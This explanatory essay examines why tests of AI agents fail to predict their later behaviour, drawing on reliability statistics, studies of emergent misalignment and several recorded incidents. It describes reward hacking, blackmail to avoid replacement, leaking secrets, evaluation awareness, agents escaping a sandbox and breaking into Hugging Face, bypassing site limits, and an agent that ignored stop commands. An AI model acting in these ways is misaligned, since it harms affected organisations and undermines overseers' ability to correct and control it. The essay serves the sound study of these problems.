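Accuracy can fall long before any text drops out of the context window. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Three further experiments with new chains, one of them on a model from another developer, also found the gap. The main cause seems to have been the longer list of numbers in the prompt, although the extra text was tiny compared with what an agent accumulates over a weekend of work. Larger models may cope much better. Sinha and colleagues found that models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns if the record contained no errors.

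### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent steps without a mistake, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. Sinha and colleagues express this as the number of steps $H$ that an agent can complete with overall probability $s$ if it gets each step right with probability $p$:

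$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable has an even chance of completing 693. This makes long jobs hard to forecast from short trials. An engineer who doesn't know which of the two agents she has would usually see one error or none in a 50-step trial of either. But on a 100-step job, the first agent will usually fail and the second will usually succeed.

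Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $T$ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on eight-hour tasks. The same agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about three and a half minutes, because solving $2^{-t/T} = 0.99$ gives $t \approx 0.0145\,T$.

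The model fitted the data METR had at the time about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

The formula makes strong assumptions. It treats every mistake as final, while a real agent may run a test, notice the fault and repair it. It also treats the steps as independent. If an agent misunderstands its instruction in one run out of a hundred and then gets every step wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99 runs, its average reliability per step is 99%. Its chance of completing a 100-step job is also 99%, but the formula would give 37%. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed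 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty.

Ord himself no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which he published in February 2026, he accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, $k$, to the formula:

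$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is the half-life model. If $k$ is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further through a task. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for humans was 0.37. With $k$ below 1 instead of 1, the agent with a four-hour half-life can sometimes complete longer tasks, but the tasks it can complete reliably are far shorter.

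| Required success rate | Task length if $k = 1$ | Task length if $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 hours | 12.7 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 77 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds |

The last row is very uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A company that needs its agent to be right 99 times out of 100 is therefore relying on a poorly measured part of the curve.

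It's also unclear whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The risk is constant within each task. Across all tasks, the agent succeeds 36% of the time at eight hours and 25% at sixteen, whereas a single half-life would predict a drop to 13%. The risk appears to fall only because the agent has already failed almost all of the hard tasks by eight hours. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that success rates at different task lengths aren't enough to distinguish a falling risk from a mixture of this kind, and that Hamilton's result is even compatible with a risk that rises during each task.

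Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate the two explanations, and METR's results suggest that differences between tasks matter a great deal. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The engineer would be uncertain about such an agent largely because she wouldn't know which kind of task she had given it, so she might learn more from one trial run than from the agent's average success rate.

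### Rare behaviour in millions of runs

An agent that behaves well in every test may still do something alarming once many people use it. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.001. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the agent fails less than about once in 1,000 runs, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate might be far lower, but the developer would need about three million clean tests to show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million.

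Agents already work on a large scale. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In an earlier Anthropic sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small number of tests. An ordinary test records only whether a prompt produced the unwanted behaviour. The researchers instead measured how likely each prompt was to produce it, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs or by running the same prompt many times. This can identify a prompt that produces the behaviour 1% of the time, which would usually look safe in a single test.

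Most prompts have tiny probabilities, so much of the risk comes from the worst few. To estimate how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set, Jones and colleagues borrowed from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. They converted each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$ it approximately follows a straight line:

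$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test set and extended the line. This lets a developer with 1,000 test prompts estimate the probability for the worst prompt in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues first tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt, the method produced forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they lead developers to underestimate the risk.

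A second experiment tested behaviour closer to what people fear from agents. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant. They then tested how the model, under these instructions, answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was much smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, on questions where no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's quiz answers may also differ from what it does when it has real tools.

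A behaviour can be likely to appear over many prompts even if no single prompt is likely to produce it. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing some behaviour, there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once. Measuring probabilities that small by repetition takes a very large number of runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number by steering a copy of the model towards harmful outputs, so that they appear often, and then correcting the estimate for the steering.

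Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only on prompt sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, although they expect the method to work beyond that. They also assumed that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test. That is a reasonable starting point for a chatbot whose users keep asking similar questions, but it's much harder to satisfy for an agent, because the agent's own actions produce much of what it later reads. What the cloud agent sees on turn 900 depends on its previous 899 choices, and the developer's tests may never have put it in a similar position.

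## How misalignment makes tests a poor guide to later behaviour

When an agent reaches a situation that its tests never covered, its behaviour depends on its aim, which its record may not reveal. Suppose the cloud agent has worked for a year in accounts where idle servers were the only expense it could cut, and it has cut them every time. It would have this record whether it aimed to remove waste or to make the bill as small as possible. The engineer can't tell which aim it has until it comes across backups, which cost money to store but aren't waste. An agent that aims for the smallest bill would delete them.

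### Many aims fit the same record

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot that developers train to find a red square in a labyrinth. Once the robot is good at this, the developers may assume that it has learned to value reaching the square, but it may have learned to value red ground instead. In the labyrinth both aims lead to the same behaviour, because the square is the only red ground there. If the developers release the robot into the world and it gets hold of red paint, it may start painting every centimetre of the ground.

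Testing the robot in more labyrinths wouldn't reveal the problem. Let $A$ be the aim of reaching the square, $B$ the aim of having red ground, and $D$ the record of what the robot has done. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two aims once the developers have seen the record:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both aims make the record equally likely, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the record covers ten labyrinths or ten thousand. A single labyrinth with a pot of paint in it might show which aim the agent has, but the developers would first have to think of including the paint.

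Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can simply look up an aim that a system acquired in training. Engineers would know the aim if they had written it into the system themselves, but the most promising systems learn by reducing an error score, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call writing an aim into such systems a technological fantasy.

Poor results can mislead too, because a system may fail through lack of ability rather than misalignment. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) describes a crude chess program that tries to win, as its designer wants, but isn't good enough to beat mediocre opponents. Conversely, a person may do what someone else wants because they share the same goals or because they have no choice, and an AI system may behave well only because its developers control it. If that control weakens, the system's good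 record is no longer much of a guide to its later behaviour.

### Leaving out something people value

Sometimes the developers give the agent the wrong aim to begin with. What people want is often hard to measure, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives test scores for education and step counts for health as examples. The size of the cloud bill is a proxy for running the company's computers economically, but it takes no account of the backups.

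Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when an agent pursues such a proxy as far as it can. Their model makes five assumptions:

1. The state of the world consists of $L$ attributes that people value, each with a lowest possible value.
2. People's utility $U$ rises continuously with every attribute.
3. Resources are limited. A state is possible only if its cost $C$ is at most zero, and $C$ also rises continuously with every attribute.
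4. The proxy rises with each of $J$ attributes, where $J$ is less than $L$, and ignores the rest.
5. The agent keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that people value but that is missing from the proxy the agent optimizes will be at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could reduce a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. The main theorem adds a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, people's utility ends up below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

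Neth has a small example with two attributes, $x$ and $y$. Utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Suppose the cloud agent pursues only saving money, regardless of how well the company's data is protected. It might first use up the spare resources and then start giving up protection to save more.

| Stage | Savings ($x$) | Protection ($y$) | Utility ($x + y$) |
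|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some protection traded away | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Savings at their maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Savings rise at every stage. A manager who tested the agent only as far as the second row would see savings and utility rise together, and might reasonably let it continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a website that ranks content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but their proxy covers only two of the four. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two they choose.

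Neth has two objections to the theorem. First, it predicts harm only if things can get bad enough. If the company starts with $x$ and $y$ both at 2, it ends up slightly better off, with utility of 4.25 instead of 4, because protection can't fall below zero. If protection could fall to −10, utility would end at about −5.7. Second, compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound, yet a proxy can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

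Neth therefore proposes a different condition. Some attribute missing from the proxy must be above its minimum today, and any state in which it is at its minimum must be worse than today. If so, an agent that maximises the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. Backups plausibly meet this condition, since a company would be worse off with none than it is now, however small its bill. None of these results shows how soon the harm arrives, but a more capable agent will probably cause it sooner because it is better at finding savings.

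Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the harm by revising the proxy at regular intervals. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. The same incomplete instruction is therefore more dangerous for an agent that runs unchecked from Friday to Monday than for one that reports every hour.

### Getting the score without doing the job

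*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a simple programming example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A model has to write a function that checks whether one list contains another, and the training software marks the answer wrong if it fails any of three tests. The model writes a function that just ends the program, sending a signal that means "finished successfully". The program stops before any test can fail, and the model gets full marks.

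Here the model hasn't achieved even what the developers tried to measure, whereas the cloud agent that deletes backups does lower the bill. Someone who looks only at the pass rate will think the model has become a better programmer. If the developers reward that pass rate in training, they will also teach the model to repeat the behaviour.

We also can't tell from a model's score whether it has learned to cheat only on programming tests or to cheat more generally.

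### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have seen language models learn something much broader than their training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

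Neither of the two control groups in the original experiment became broadly misaligned. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the result depended on whether the answers implied bad intentions.

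In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment and extended it to other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other topics, then gave the resulting models 44 unrelated prompts. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and people checking the training data are more likely to miss the subtle errors.

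The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers instead of showing it examples. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". The researchers think that a model learns how various kinds of character behave from its original training text, and that narrow training can strengthen one of the nastier ones. To test this, they used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features. Strengthening one feature, which they associate with a toxic character, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

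Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening just one of these features could raise the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This work gives developers some evidence about what a model has learned that they can't get from its answers. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect misalignment from the toxic feature before the model's sampled answers showed any. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may therefore be too pessimistic about finding out what a system has learned, although a feature linked to villains gives far less than a full account of an agent's aims.

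The misalignment is also uneven. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on wrong advice, which raised its share of misaligned answers from less than 5% to more than 40%. It went wrong most often on questions about safety and harm, and less often on everyday interpersonal advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be after narrow training, using the model's internal activity on that question before the training. But a developer could use this method only on questions she had thought to ask.

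All of these experiments used deliberately bad training data. A study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2025, came closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Learning to cheat on programming tasks led to deception and sabotage elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a model that hacked rewards on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

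The Anthropic researchers then gave their model standard safety training, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled a chat, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. A company that tested the model only in conversation would have found nothing wrong and might then have given it tools.

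### Repairs that hold only in the test

Judging by the usual tests, developers can easily remove emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues suspected that such repairs work mainly on prompts that look unlike the bad training data.

The researchers first mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the mixture. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python. The rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

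In another experiment, the training data mixed fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient with four times as many safe recipes for other dishes. The model answered normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Testers who hadn't seen the recipes wouldn't think to check whether the model behaves worse when a user mentions fishing.

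Adding good examples after the bad ones worked better. After 10,000 good examples, 0.41% of the model's answers to questions with the Python instruction were misaligned, about ten times the rate for questions without the instruction. At that rate, a million questions with the instruction would still produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

Another repair, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, and omits it when people use the model. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat can learn to cheat without also learning that it is the kind of character that breaks rules. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained two small models with a sentence in the prompt that pointed to a loophole. The models exploited the loophole almost every time, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the sentence. In Anthropic's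 study, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using the method to train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues found that other wording can bring the behaviour back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted the biography of Adolf Hitler, along with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without that instruction, but did so almost every time with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona at a substantial rate. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" never triggered it in some models but did so up to 90% of the time in others, although their training differed only by random variation.

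These experiments were small, used strange data and, unlike Anthropic's, did not involve reinforcement learning. Inoculation also left less hidden misalignment when the training data came from the model itself or included written reasoning. In one comparison, adding reasoning and changing the training set-up reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%. The results still give reason to doubt a clean score on a fixed list of questions, because the phrases that reveal misalignment depend on details of the training data that a tester may not know.

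### Sixteen models in a dilemma

A model may also behave well until its instructions conflict with something else. *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues, put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. The models could read every message and send their own without approval. Their instructions were to serve American interests. From the emails, a model learned that the company was adopting a more global strategy and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that shared the new goals. It also learned that Johnson was having an affair.

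The researchers ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, while Llama 4 Maverick never did. In many cases the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then recommended it anyway, often to stay in operation, which helps with almost any goal.

In a second version, the model had no special goal and its replacement had the same priorities, so the only pressure was the threat of replacement. A third version removed the threat but kept the conflict over goals, and gave the model a chance to leak confidential military blueprints to a rival company. The table gives the results for six of the models.

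| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

A model's result in one column is a poor guide to its result in another. Qwen3-235B seemed one of the safest models when tested for blackmail, but it leaked the blueprints in three runs out of four. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone when it faced only the threat, but did so in most runs when it also faced a conflict over goals.

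When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. An ordinary test of an email assistant would look much like this control version, and every model would pass it. Direct instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

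Anthropic largely agrees with the objection that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers ruled out harmless alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be contacted. They also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of Anthropic's own models misbehave more often. Anthropic considered it unlikely that any of the exact scenarios would occur, and at the time it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

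The objection is a good reason not to treat 96% as an estimate of how often agents blackmail people, but a weaker reason to dismiss the comparisons. The researchers had not tuned the prompts for other companies' models, yet most of those models misbehaved too. The control version was just as artificial as the others, and models almost never misbehaved in it, so artificiality alone doesn't explain the blackmail. But developers have since replaced all 16 models, and their successors may behave quite differently under the same pressures.

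### When a model recognises a test

Contrived scenarios cause a further problem, because a model may notice that they are contrived. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, may behave differently in the two situations. The repaired models in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments didn't need this ability to pass, since the standard questions lacked the cues that set off the bad behaviour. A model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test could pass even one that contained such cues.

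Anthropic looked for such a difference in Claude Opus 4 by telling the model, in the blackmail scenario, to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 500 runs, the model concluded that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and it didn't commit itself in the rest. It used blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it called tests and 55.1% of those it called real.

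The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the researchers didn't randomly assign whether the model believed it was being tested. The model may have reasoned more carefully in some runs, making it more likely both to notice the artificial details and to reject blackmail. Anthropic also points out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision.

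If recognition does change behaviour, a test can understate the danger by a predictable amount. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability $q$. It misbehaves at rate $r_T$ when it thinks it is in a test, and at rate $r_R$ when it thinks the situation is real. The rate that the tester measures is

$$m = q\,r_T + (1 - q)\,r_R$$

If we leave out the runs in which Claude Opus 4 didn't commit itself on whether the situation was real, $q$ was about 0.75, which gives a measured rate of about 19%. If the model took every real situation to be real, its rate in use would be 55%. If a later model had the same two rates but recognised 95% of tests, its measured rate would be about 9%. A developer might conclude that the new model was twice as safe, although both models would have the same 55% rate in use.

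## How the three factors combined in recorded incidents

A misaligned agent can do only as much damage as its skills allow. Suppose the cloud agent aims for the smallest possible bill and the company has locked its backups. A weak agent couldn't unlock them, but a stronger one with the same aim might find a fault in the lock and delete them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise found in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026) that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do.

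Autonomy gives the agent a chance to use the loophole. An engineer who approves each change would see a request to unlock the backups and refuse it. An agent left unsupervised over a weekend could find the fault on Friday night and delete the backups on Sunday. Checking each step separately may not be enough, because a harmful plan can consist of steps that look harmless. OpenAI has added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*).

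Greater capability also leads people to grant more autonomy. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a natural incentive to check capable models less, because they can do more useful work alone. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it was using this model heavily for programming and other agent work, although it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. After a year of good results, the manager of the cloud agent might likewise be tempted to see paying an engineer to approve every change as a waste of money.

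### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, without access to the internet. To see the models' full abilities, it left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

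Some of the agents got onto the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own tests until 20 July.

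It was foreseeable that agents would cheat in some way. Researchers had known about reward hacking for years, and the test gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some tasks may have had no solution. The agents also rarely gave up. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that some agents would look for answers elsewhere, though not that they would look on Hugging Face's servers. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

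How far the cheating went was harder to predict. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had read about the test online and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Because of this, some continued the attack for days. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the extra effort couldn't have raised their scores. An observer who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed, might therefore have predicted that they would stop. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the incident, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage.

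The biggest surprise was that the agents cooperated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Cotra had expected to find that only a few agents had escaped.

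The agents divided up the work. Some stopped pursuing their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access as instrumental goals that might help the group. One agent paused because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. But agents also got in each other's way, and some read the messages and refused to take part.

Nobody seems to have foreseen cooperation on this scale, but there were warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining access to the internet. By June, someone with all the information inside OpenAI could have predicted that agents would try to communicate again, even if hundreds of them working together would still have been a shock. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it didn't know how significant the messages were,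 and the repairs happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and the agents soon built another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

The agents' capability let them combine several previously unknown security flaws. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the test itself was normal but the models had become more powerful. OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It believes the communication began when models generalised from training in which it had allowed agents to work in teams.

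Autonomy's role was less straightforward. People usually decide how much autonomy an agent has, and OpenAI had given these agents narrow permissions, but the agents widened them by breaking through the restrictions. They also had plenty of time. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

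OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold. Because the model's behaviour depended so heavily on this setup, it is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to the model.

### Ordinary tasks on real websites

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to hack something, but in October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions during much more ordinary work. The tasks included searching the web, analysing scientific data, filling in forms and collecting information, according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026). Anthropic wanted Claude to complete these tasks within the limits it encountered, or to stop if it couldn't.

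Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that its owner had restricted or charged for, or got around limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the cases were much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

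In most of the cases, when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. That general behaviour was foreseeable. In April, Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, and in August, OpenAI had named persistence as a cause of the Hugging Face attack. It would have been much harder to predict which website Claude would use or which form it would submit. The behaviour may also have been more surprising because the tasks were ordinary, since a tester who expects trouble in a hacking exercise might not expect it when an agent is only collecting data.

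Capability seems to have mattered less here than at Hugging Face, since the server flaw was basic and submitting a form takes little skill. Access to the live internet mattered more, because it let a mistake in a test affect a real organisation. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

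Misalignment is harder to judge in these cases because some of the instructions were unclear. PyTorchKR reports that Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating which targets, actions and parts of the network were allowed. Anthropic also points out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. An agent told only to "get the data" must decide whether a fee is an obstacle to get around or a reason to ask first. If it regularly gets around the fee without asking, it has a misaligned tendency, even though a clearer instruction might have prevented the harm.

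### The inbox and the lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop. It kept going, and she had to run to the agent's computer to stop it. Willison (2026) reproduces her account, along with a description of her screenshot.

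Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

Yue said the scaffold lost her instruction when it summarised earlier text, because her inbox was too big for the agent's context window. This is consistent with *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Those weeks were poor evidence of how the agent would handle the real inbox, because the small one hadn't caused the scaffold to drop her instruction.

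Yue's explanation may be incomplete. Afterwards she asked the agent if it could recall her rule about waiting for approval, and it replied that it could and that it had broken the rule. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the rule and a language model's account of its own past can be wrong. But the lost instruction can't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. They might not have reached the model while it was working, or it might have received them and carried on. Yue had also deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to "be proactive", and she told another user that she didn't yet know whether she had missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

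People who knew how scaffolds shorten long records could have foreseen that a rule might disappear and the agent might then delete something. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent's failure to respond to her messages was more surprising, because users tend to assume they can stop an agent by telling it to stop.

Autonomy probably contributed most here. The agent had permission to delete emails, and the only safeguard was a rule it could forget. A confirmation button built into the email program would have worked whether or not the agent remembered the rule. The agent needed little capability to do the damage, and a better memory might have prevented it. It's doubtful that the agent was misaligned. Forgetting a rule once is a mistake, although an agent with a strong tendency to ask before deleting things might have asked anyway.

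### How often agents exceed their authority

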